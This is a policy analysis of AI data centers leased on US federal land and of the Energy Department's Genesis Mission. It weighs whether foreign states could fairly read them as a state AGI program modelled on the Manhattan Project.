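# How China and other states read US AI data centers on federal land: commercial leasing or a state AGI program?

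## What AI data centers are being built on federal land, and who controls them?

Since 2025 the United States government has offered land at former nuclear weapons plants, national laboratories and military bases to companies that build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Observers can read this as commercial leasing, in which the government supplies large, well-connected plots to developers who struggle to get land and electricity. They can also read it as the start of a state weapons project like the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, with a strategic technology gathered on government land so that the United States gets it first. Workers at several of these sites once made uranium and plutonium for bombs, which encourages the second reading. So does a Department of Energy announcement of July 2025, in which Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the siting plan a step to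 "accelerate the next Manhattan Project".

### Terms and the wartime precedent

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It depends on specialized chips and electricity, so developers give the size of a data center in megawatts or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes, according to a rule of thumb in *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a state AGI program, a government directs, funds and controls the effort to build AGI, regardless of who does the work.

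The phrase "whoever does the work" matters because private firms and universities did much of the work on the Manhattan Project, which the US Army Corps of Engineers ran from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide operated the K-25 uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the land, the plants and the product. Congress paid roughly $2 billion, though most of its members did not know what the money was for, and Groves decided what each contractor made and who could know about it. An observer can therefore learn very little about who controls a federal AI site from the presence of private companies there, and would need to examine the contracts.

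How other states read these data centers matters because states sometimes act against a rival's weapons program before it succeeds. A government that wanted to stop a half-built data center would be considering prevention, which means acting to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later on, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Preemption means striking first against an attack believed to be imminent, as Israel said it was doing against Egypt in 1967, and a half-built data center poses no imminent threat of attack.

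### From executive order to tender

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which told the Energy and Defense Departments to find federal sites where companies could lease land and build large AI data centers at their own expense, along with enough clean power to run them. Donald Trump kept the leasing plan, and the Energy Department named 16 candidate sites in April. On July 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which revoked Biden's order. The new order dropped the clean energy rules and streamlined permitting reviews, as RCR Wireless reported in *US DoE selects four federal sites for AI DC projects*. The department then chose Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina as the first four sites.

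Under both presidents, companies financed data centers on land the government supplied. The Department of Energy found the companies through ordinary competitive tender. It asked for proposals for Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Idaho in September 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025), and for Paducah in November.

### The Energy Department's sites

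The biggest project is at the Portsmouth plant near Piketon, Ohio, which is not one of the four sites. The government enriched uranium there during the Cold War, and Wright and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick broke ground on the new project in March 2026. The developer, SB Energy, is a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank. It plans 10 gigawatts of data centers and 10 gigawatts of new power generation, nearly all of it gas. The Department of Energy (2026) said in a fact sheet that it was leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, which had promised to pay for new transmission lines and a faster cleanup of the contaminated site. The first phase takes up 189 acres of the federal property, according to the department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026).

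It is unclear how much of the rest of the Portsmouth project will stand on federal land, which complicates any reading of Portsmouth as the flagship of a government program. Two months after the groundbreaking, SB Energy applied to Ohio's environmental regulator for a permit to build a 10-gigawatt complex on about 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland, north and east of the plant. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's statement that this was the same 10 gigawatts, not a second campus, and that the company had not decided how to divide it between federal and private land. In a notice to the federal permitting authorities, SB Energy described the complex as "next to" the department's plant.

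The customer is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It agreed in August 2026 to lease about 8 gigawatts for 20 years, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028, as Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. SB Energy will build, own and operate the buildings. Nvidia, the chip designer, will be the exclusive supplier of computing equipment and will back the first 4.25 gigawatts with its own credit, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), in *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, the announcement of the law firm that advised the developer. (The firm counts "IT gigawatts", meaning power that reaches the computers. Cooling and other losses come on top, so 8 of these may fill most of a 10-gigawatt campus.)

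Paducah follows the same pattern with different companies. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and operate the campus, and the utility NextEra Energy will build and own its power plant. The Department of Energy announced in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) that private investors would put in more than $100 billion and that construction should finish in 2031. In *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, Tamborrino (2026) gives a completion date of 2032 and distinguishes 1.8 gigawatts of utility capacity from about 1.2 gigawatts of computing. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power contract.

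The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal, is the landlord at Savannah River. Reactors there produced about 36 tonnes of plutonium between 1953 and 1988, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). If any of these leases had a weapons purpose, one would look for it here. In July 2026 the NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation. The choice was not a final award (NNSA, 2026).

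The department had offered two parcels at Oak Ridge, one of which includes 83 acres of the old K-25 site, and companies sent in proposals. By late August 2026 it was turning them all down for the time being. A spokesman told Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that the department would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, and gave no other reason. A state program run like the Manhattan Project seems unlikely to have shelved Oak Ridge for that reason. The department seems to have named no developer for Idaho.

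The Department of Energy describes these projects as economic redevelopment. Its "American Energy Hubs" initiative transfers cleaned-up weapons land to any industry willing to take it, and at Oak Ridge the recipients so far are mostly nuclear fuel and reactor companies. The government has transferred more than 2,500 acres there to the local community, according to the department's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State Launches Nation's Next American Energy Hub* (2026).

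### Military bases

The armed services also offer land for data centers under their own leasing powers. The Air Force was the first, inviting proposals in October 2025 for projects of at least 100 megawatts on over 3,000 acres at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. In February 2026 it began gauging developers' interest in three more installations in Alaska, and in April it reported further steps toward one or more data centers there, according to notices from the U.S. Space Force (2026).

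The Army started later but is further along. In March 2026 it conditionally selected Carlyle, an investment firm, for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and CyrusOne, a data center operator, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. It expected operations to begin at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027 and at Dugway in fiscal year 2029, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026).

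In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, with proposals due by January 18, 2027. It would prefer a power plant with a data center attached and would consider a power plant alone, but it will reject a data center alone, as Cook (2026) reported in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. Developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. The Army's willingness to consider bids with no computers suggests that it is more worried about blackouts than about racing to build AGI.

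*US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) connects the offer to the Army's Strategic Capital Initiative, a February 2026 program to draw private equity and bank money into defense infrastructure.

### One lease, step by step

At Fort Bliss, the Army will lease land to a private developer and take computing instead of cash in return. It will do this through an enhanced use lease, a long lease of military land to a private developer in return for rent or services. Congress authorized such leases in section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code, for land that the military does not currently need but does not want to give up.

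The Army first holds a competition and gives the winner an exclusive right to negotiate. Carlyle reached that stage in March. The Army described the deal as "not yet final", and the Corps of Engineers took on the lease talks and the environmental review.

Then comes the term. By law five years is the normal limit, but the secretary of the Army may go longer if that would promote national defense or the public interest. For the first two Army sites the leases are to run 50 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). (The nine-base offer of November has a 25-year term with a possible extension.)

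The law also requires the Army to get at least fair market value for the land, in cash or in kind. Nieberg (2026) explains in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* that the in-kind payment at Fort Bliss is access to computing power. Negotiators still have to settle how much computing power the Army will get for the 1,384 acres of desert.

Carlyle must finance, build, operate and maintain the data center, and take it down at the end. The Army pays nothing up front. The chips should therefore belong to Carlyle's project or to the companies that rent space in it. *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"), an article by 李 (Li Jia) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays a *Financial Times* figure of about $2 billion for each of the two Army projects. At Paducah's cost per megawatt, $2 billion would pay for only about 36 megawatts. Either the Army sites will be small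 or, more likely, the figure covers only the buildings and tenants will supply their own hardware.

The Army calls the facility commercial and has not named any tenants. Carlyle is responsible for finding them. The Army will be one user among others and will get its share in exchange for land. Li writes that the Army hopes, in the longer term, to combine commercial computing, the processing of sensitive military data and on-site power on one campus. If that happens, part of Fort Bliss will do military work, and a foreign analyst would be right to count that part as military.

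The Air Force's terms are looser still. Private companies will own the data centers and pay cash, or something of equal value, for the land. The Department of the Air Force says in its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* that the centers will mainly serve commercial customers and that it neither requires nor guarantees any use of them by its own units. If an Air Force unit became a customer, it would sign a contract with the owner separate from the lease. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force requires first refusal on the electricity during a grid outage. It also hopes to move the base fence so that data center staff can come and go without passing through military security.

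### How far the sites have got

No data center from these tenders has begun operating. Headlines about a 10-gigawatt campus "on federal land" don't distinguish between a site that officials have announced, one that a company has leased, one under construction and one in operation.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, for OpenAI | 10 GW, partly on private land | Early site work; first 800 MW due 2028 |
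| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Partnership announced; lease still being completed in August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease under negotiation |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | – | Proposals declined for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | None known | – | Tender of 2025 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Selected for exclusive talks in March |
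| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Selected for exclusive talks in March |
| Five Air Force bases | – | 100 MW or more per project | Tender of October 2025 |
| Three Alaska installations | – | – | Preliminary steps |
| Nine further Army bases | – | – | Proposals due January 2027 |

Portsmouth is the only site in the table with much evidence of physical work, and even that evidence is thin. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the investor newsletter *Route 23, Ohio*, reported that satellite images taken between October 27 and November 10 showed cleared land near the first two building footprints but no foundations. Despite the groundbreaking ceremony, the status of the leases is unclear. The department wrote in March that it "is leasing" the land, but in August its spokesman still spoke of getting the leases signed. Local terms were also unsettled in November, when Pike County (2026) published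 a term sheet for a campus of up to 17 buildings, seeking public comment before any definitive agreement with the company.

If built as planned, the three Energy Department projects with developers would total 12.8 gigawatts. For comparison, Meta said in 2025 that its Hyperion campus, on private land in Louisiana, could grow to 5 gigawatts, and OpenAI's first big site, on private land in Abilene, Texas, was planned at about 1.2. Paducah and Savannah River would each be roughly the size of Abilene. Portsmouth would be much larger than Hyperion, but it may end up mostly on farmland rather than federal land. Without Portsmouth, federally sited compute (AI data centers on land the US government owns, whoever owns the buildings and chips) looks like an ordinary part of a private building boom, some years behind the leaders.

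### Five tests of a state AGI program

The wartime project suggests five questions about any supposed successor: who owns the facilities, who directs the work, who pays, how much the government hides, and whether the aim is to build AGI. Direction, funding and aim matter most, while ownership and secrecy are only clues. A government that directs and funds an effort to build AGI has a state program even if it rents every building and announces everything. The Apollo moon landings, for example, were a state program run in public. The answers below cover only the leased data centers, not the Energy Department's own supercomputers, which are government property and serve the Genesis Mission, the department's program to speed up science with AI.

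The government keeps the land, but private companies will own the data centers built on it, both at Portsmouth and on Air Force bases. The owner at Portsmouth, the largest campus, will be SB Energy, a subsidiary of a Japanese conglomerate, which would be an unusual owner for a national weapons program. The only other AI-related asset in which the US government may take a stake is the power supply. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of SB Energy's securities filing, the gas plants at Portsmouth are meant for a vehicle that the US Commerce Department and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation would own together. SB Energy also says in the filing that it has signed no agreement with any government body about the plants.

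The contrast with Groves is sharpest in who directs the work. The published terms cover megawatts, water, backup power, environmental review and relations with the neighbors, but none gives an official any say over which models a tenant trains or what the models are for. The government does have some leverage as landlord, because Section 2667 lets a military department revoke a lease at any time unless the secretary has agreed to leave that power out. Developers who are borrowing billions will presumably press for that omission. But the power to evict a tenant gives much less control than the power to run its research. The leases also don't show what an agency later buys from the tenant, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The Air Force has said its units could become customers under separate contracts, and those contracts, if they ever exist, could be classified.

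Money flows mostly toward the government. Brookfield's partners are to bring $100 billion to Paducah, the Air Force will collect rent, and the Army will get its computing without an appropriation. The projects also receive some public support. SB Energy will pay no property tax on the part of its campus that stands on Energy Department land. Pike County proposes to exempt each building from real property tax for 15 years, in return for payments that would total $1.5 billion if all 17 are built. Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement between the two governments, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). A skeptical reader in Beijing could fairly call that state-arranged finance, although it pays for turbines and the main government behind it is Japan's.

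These data centers are being sited with almost no secrecy. The tenders are public, the Air Force answers frequently asked questions, a county posts its draft terms online, and reporters can get the acreage from a wetlands permit. By contrast, most workers at Oak Ridge in 1943 did not know what they were making. But this openness does not extend to the computing done inside the buildings. OpenAI does not publish its training runs, wherever they take place, and a foreign intelligence service would have as much trouble seeing into a leased hall at Portsmouth as into one on private land in Texas.

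The aim is the hardest of the five to dismiss. The government wants these sites to bring cheap electricity, jobs, cleanup money and victory in an "AI race" that its lease announcements don't define. The Energy Department has also said that the Ohio campus "could" give dedicated support to research on fusion, quantum computing and national defense, but this is not a lease term. OpenAI, the tenant at the Portsmouth site in Pike County, has said since its founding that it means to build AGI. If it succeeds using computers there, AGI will have been developed at least partly on the grounds of an American uranium plant, at a site where two cabinet secretaries were photographed at the groundbreaking. AGI would still be the company's goal, but that may not reassure a foreign analyst who cares mainly about who ends up with the technology.

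## What is the Genesis Mission, and is AGI its goal?

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department leads it, mostly through its 17 national laboratories. Unlike the leased data centers, Genesis is a government program, because officials set its goals, choose its projects and pay for much of the work. Its stated aim is faster science, and the order does not mention AGI. A foreign analyst who doubts this can look at what the program buys, whose models it runs and how much of the work concerns weapons.

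### What the order requires

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The press release issued the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (White House, 2025), cites the Apollo program instead. Energy Secretary Wright used both comparisons, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The difference matters to a rival because only the Manhattan Project made a weapon.

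Most of the order concerns a shared computing system, the American Science and Security Platform, which the energy secretary must set up and operate. It has six parts:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing, with enough capacity to train large models;
- AI frameworks, including agents (software that carries out a series of steps toward a goal by itself);
- tools for prediction, simulation and design;
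- foundation models for individual scientific fields, meaning large models that researchers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks;
- secure access to federal, proprietary, open and computer-generated datasets;
- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing.

The White House describes the result as a "closed-loop" platform. In a materials project, for example, a model would predict which compounds are worth making, robots would make and measure them, and the measurements would go back into the model.

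The order also sets deadlines, none of which concerns how capable a model must become. The secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify the computers available to the program, and 120 to choose the first datasets and models and plan how to bring in outside data. A review of robotic laboratories was due by day 240. By day 270, which fell on August 21, 2026, the secretary had to "seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, points out in online notes on the program that the order tells the secretary to identify computers, not to buy them.

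Companies and universities can join under standard agreements on data use and model sharing. The secretary must write the rules on who owns, licenses and sells the program's inventions, including those from AI-run experiments. The secretary must also vet everyone who gets access. Classification, privacy and export-control laws apply. The order does not transfer a partner's own models to the government.

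The order provided no money. It applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, noted that an executive order cannot itself provide new funding or legal authority. The Biden administration had already proposed a similar program, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology, but it never got beyond planning, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a report from the Institute for Progress, another think tank.

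The program's best-known target isn't in the order either. The Department of Energy (2026) describes it as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) refers to doubling research "output", which is easier. A country can double its output by spending twice as much, while raising productivity means getting more from each dollar or researcher.

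### The first year

In February 2026 the Department of Energy published *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, a list of 26 challenges ranging from fusion power and critical minerals to water forecasting and particle physics. A few have measurable targets. For example, AI should at least double the speed of deploying nuclear reactors and cut their operating costs by more than half. None of the challenges is to build a more general AI.

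Research teams then competed for funding. In July the department selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project, at $60 million over three years, applies AI to building and running nuclear plants.

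Six more small projects and 12 larger ones followed in October, with $159 million for the larger group. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects, one more than the sum of the two rounds. The October winners include a digital replica of a fusion machine, a database of RNA structures for engineering crops and microbes, and an effort to find geothermal reservoirs. The department wrote that these projects would advance "Super Intelligence", but federal agencies have had to use that term for all AI since September.

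Companies have pledged more than the department has awarded. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission Consortium, the body through which outside organizations take part. Nvidia promised $1 billion, the chip designer AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed. The commitments are AI tools and computing credits, not cash, and a credit presumably costs a cloud company less to supply than its stated value.

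The most widely repeated figure was the "more than $5 billion" that the White House announced on July 22. It covers research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities from more than 15 agencies, and the White House release gives no breakdown. Burt (2026) attributed the figure to the Energy Department in the headline *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*.

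Other sources give some of the agencies' contributions. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reported more than $250 million from the Energy Department and, by its administrator's estimate, more than $100 million from NASA over several years. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* reports about $110 million more, some of it from fiscal year 2025, which ended eight weeks before Trump signed the order. Together these come to about $2 billion, three-quarters of it from the Defense Department.

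Much of this is money agencies would have had anyway. According to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department's first Genesis money, $320 million in December 2025, went largely to national laboratories. Lockwood argues that the department relabeled existing funds to produce both that sum and the $293 million it set aside for the research competition. IFP gives a similar but milder account, tracing most of the money to regular appropriations, plus a 2025 budget law that provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million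 for the nuclear weapons agency.

The budget request for 2027 follows the same pattern. It would provide $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers under a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum and cut the department's Office of Science by 13%, FedScoop reported. Overall, the offices under the department's science chief would gain only $116 million, for a total of $8.38 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Shortly before the July awards, IFP reported that the House had signaled it would leave out the $1.2 billion and that the Senate was undecided.

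Genesis still aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), a first-anniversary interview with Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the program. In February, Gil described the finished system as an "internet of science" that links technology companies, universities and the laboratories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Concerns about the rest of the department's research budget also came up in the AIP interview. Those concerns have some basis, since the 2027 request would cut Basic Energy Sciences, one of the department's main research programs, by 20%, according to AIP.

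### The weapons work

Almost a third of the February challenges concern nuclear weapons or nuclear threats. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counted seven, but the department's list has eight such titles. The article seems to have left out the one on materials for "strategic deterrence". Five of the eight serve the American arsenal, and the other three are meant to detect or trace nuclear threats from elsewhere.

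| No. | Challenge | Task for AI | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Materials for deterrence | Automate the testing and approval of new materials | Arsenal |
| 21 | Historic nuclear data | Search old test results, handwritten notes and film | Arsenal |
| 22 | Experimental capacity | Schedule experiments and steer them as they run | Arsenal |
| 23 | Design and production | Tighten the handoff from weapon designers to factories | Arsenal |
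| 25 | Production and safety | Speed up safety planning at hazardous plants | Arsenal |
| 20 | Threat assessment | Combine sensor data, simulations and intelligence to spot attacks | Threat detection |
| 24 | Safeguarding materials | Look for suspicious movements of nuclear material | Threat detection |
| 26 | Attribution | Trace radioactive material to its source | Threat detection |

Scientific American placed the design and production challenge nearer the frightening end of the range because it would speed up work on modernized weapons. Herbert Lin, a Stanford security researcher, told the magazine that nobody has proposed letting AI decide on a launch. He regards the program as another step in a long history of using computers in weapons work.

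The rest of the list isn't purely civilian either. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told the magazine that much of the science has both civilian and military uses. Particle accelerators, for example, can help show how particles behave inside a weapon.

In July the White House added a more direct challenge. The Defense Department and the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, are to use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components.

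The order puts open science and weapons research on one platform, with classification rules to separate them. Their funding is easier to distinguish. The 12 large awards made in October came through the Office of Science and are for subjects such as enzymes, microchips and particle physics, while the 2025 budget law gave the NNSA separate funding. The NNSA also has new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025) lists them alongside the science machines.

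A foreign defense ministry has good reason to watch Genesis, because the program could help the United States build and certify nuclear weapons faster. But that work uses AI to make a type of weapon that already exists. The work would worry a rival even if nobody believed AGI was possible, so it is poor evidence of an AGI program.

### Whose models, and whose computers?

A company trains a frontier general model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, on text, code and images from every subject so that the model can attempt almost any task. Genesis teams mostly build narrower models. For the nuclear cleanup challenge, the department plans to train a model on more than 30 years of operating data from its waste-processing plants. The model would predict whether a treatment that works in the laboratory will also work in a pilot plant and then at full scale. It could be very valuable, because the department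 estimates its cleanup liability at $540 billion, but it could not write a legal brief or design a chip.

Genesis relies on companies for general reasoning and programming. Award winners get AI models and software from industry partners through the platform. By mid-2026, at least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed memorandums of understanding with the department, according to IFP. Members contribute computing power, AI usage or expertise in return for access to the department's data, equipment and specialists. When a researcher uses OpenAI's credits to run its model, OpenAI still owns the model. IFP expects many of the challenges to need purpose-built models as well, but it advises the department to think carefully before paying for new ones, because industry leads the field and has far more computing power.

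The ownership of the computers is less clear. Established laboratory supercomputers, such as El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, belong to the government, but the newest machines come from partnerships with companies. The biggest of these, Solstice, is planned to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). A smaller machine there, Equinox, is to have 10,000. Argonne was also installing three other AI systems with Nvidia and other suppliers, according to the laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

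Lockwood describes Solstice and Lux, a 10,000-chip machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as Oracle cloud systems. If that is right, Oracle may own the hardware and supply the laboratories with computing time. Companies will probably use part of Solstice themselves, since it will also involve "industry investments and use cases", according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*.

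None of these machines is known to be on land that the department has leased to a data center developer. The four leasing sites in the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) include Oak Ridge but not Argonne. The laboratory at Oak Ridge shares a federal reservation with the parcels offered for lease, but the department has turned down the bids for those parcels for now.

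Gil has linked the two programs in his remarks. World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River* reports that he called one of the 2025 tenders "more than a ground lease" because a developer might use it to anchor a partnership with a national laboratory. Such a partnership would blur the line between the leased sites and Genesis, but so far developers have only been invited to form one.

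By a rough calculation, Solstice's 100,000 Blackwell chips working together could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set its reporting threshold for training runs at that level, which was then beyond any known model. Nvidia and its partners have said that scientists will use the Argonne machines to train "new frontier models" for open science, DBTA reported. But Solstice would draw only about 200 megawatts, a sixth of what OpenAI planned for its first big site at Abilene, and many research groups will want time on it.

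### Is Genesis a state AGI program?

A state AGI program would need the government to direct research aimed at AGI. The government directs the research in Genesis but hasn't made AGI its goal. At Portsmouth, the largest leased site, the tenant wants to build AGI, but the government doesn't direct its research.

Genesis gives mixed results on the other tests. The government owns the laboratories and the data, while companies own the general models and perhaps some of the newest computers. The department's three rounds of awards total roughly $750 million, about a third of what the companies have pledged in kind. Officials publish the award winners but not the classified weapons work. GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* also mentions a $1 billion agreement in June that brought in Japan as a partner. Having a foreign partner proves little about secrecy,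 since British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the Second World War.

Someone could argue that Genesis is a state AGI program, whatever officials call it. AI that could form hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results in every field on the list would be doing some of the hardest thinking that people do, and would be close to AGI. The order also seeks "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which covers building AI as well as applying it. Leading AI developers have joined, the nuclear weapons agency takes part, and the Defense Department is the largest federal contributor among those whose shares are public. Gil told Axios that he wants the government's posture toward AI to be "much more proactive" (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). Genesis would also be a good place to hide a secret AGI project, because the laboratories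 already have the big computers and the scientists with security clearances that it would need.

The evidence that Genesis is not an AGI program is stronger. A government trying to build AGI would concentrate its money and chips on a few enormous training runs, but Genesis spreads them thinly. AIP reports that the $60 million nuclear energy award was about a fifth of the July total, so the other 277 projects average less than $1 million each. IFP notes that Genesis has 26 goals, while the Manhattan Project had one. The Manhattan Project also cost about $35 billion in today's money, many times what the Energy Department has awarded. Congress has hesitated over $1.2 billion for Genesis, which would be unlikely if its members thought the program would decide the balance of power.

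The program's dependence on outside models is even stronger evidence that AGI is not its goal. Specialist models of radioactive waste, RNA and fusion plasma do not add up to a general intelligence. The general ability in Genesis comes from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on their own computers for their own customers, and those companies would keep training them if the program ended. Public documents cannot rule out a hidden project, but the same is true of any classified budget, and what is known of Genesis gives no particular reason to suspect one. Solstice is the weakest point in this argument. If the department gave most of Solstice's 100,000 chips to one general-purpose model for months at a time, the small size of the other projects would no longer be good evidence against an AGI program.

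## Which American statements suggest a state AGI program?

In November 2024, a commission made the clearest American call for a state AGI program, though it had no power to start one. Over the next two years, officials with far more power repeated its comparison with the Manhattan Project, and in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". A foreign analyst could collect many such statements, but how strongly they suggest a state program depends on whether the speakers could commit the government to anything and whether money or law followed.

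### The 2024 recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China. Congress created it in 2000, and party leaders in both houses appoint its 12 members. It holds hearings and publishes an annual report, but it cannot fund a program, and its advice is not binding.

The first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the USCC's 2024 report, is that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

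One proposal was to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to fund them. Congress usually appropriates money a year at a time, so a company that builds a large data center for the government risks losing its customer before it has recovered the cost. A multiyear contract moves much of that risk to the government.

The other was a "DX rating" for AI equipment. DX is the higher of two ratings that let the Pentagon move its orders up a supplier's queue, and it normally goes to a few top-priority programs such as the Trident nuclear missile. A chipmaker would have to put a DX order ahead of orders from its biggest commercial customers.

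A program like this would be a state effort in its funding and aim, but companies would still do the work, as DuPont did at Hanford. The contracts would determine how much control officials had over it.

The commission's definition of AGI is muddled. It covers systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but the same sentence requires them to surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is much higher and close to what AI companies mean by superintelligence. The newsletter Obsolete complained on the day of publication that it was unclear what meeting this goal would mean.

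Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* is mainly about the evidence on China. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Obsolete found that the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. The report also contained elementary mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. China's 2017 plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its target was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which Obsolete took as a sign of ordinary industrial ambition.

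Obsolete did not claim to have shown that China wasn't racing. The commission did describe government-led Chinese efforts to build advanced models, and a country can pursue AGI without using the word. But a recommendation on this scale needed better evidence than the commission gave. Obsolete compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist.

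Congress did not create the program in the session then ending or in 2025. The closest it came was probably a clause in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 that required the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. The clause did not order the Pentagon to build a system.

Helberg became an under secretary of state in 2025 and has led Pax Silica, an American initiative with partner countries on the AI supply chain. A foreign analyst could fairly point out that someone who called for a race to AGI later took office. But his job is economic diplomacy, and it gives him no laboratory to run and no authority over what AI companies train.

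### The Energy Department's Manhattan Project

Energy Secretary Wright made the Manhattan Project comparison in July 2025, when he named the first four federal sites for data centers. Trump repeated it that November in the order creating the Genesis Mission. Both men were in a position to act on what they said. Wright's department controls the land and the national laboratories, and leases and research awards followed.

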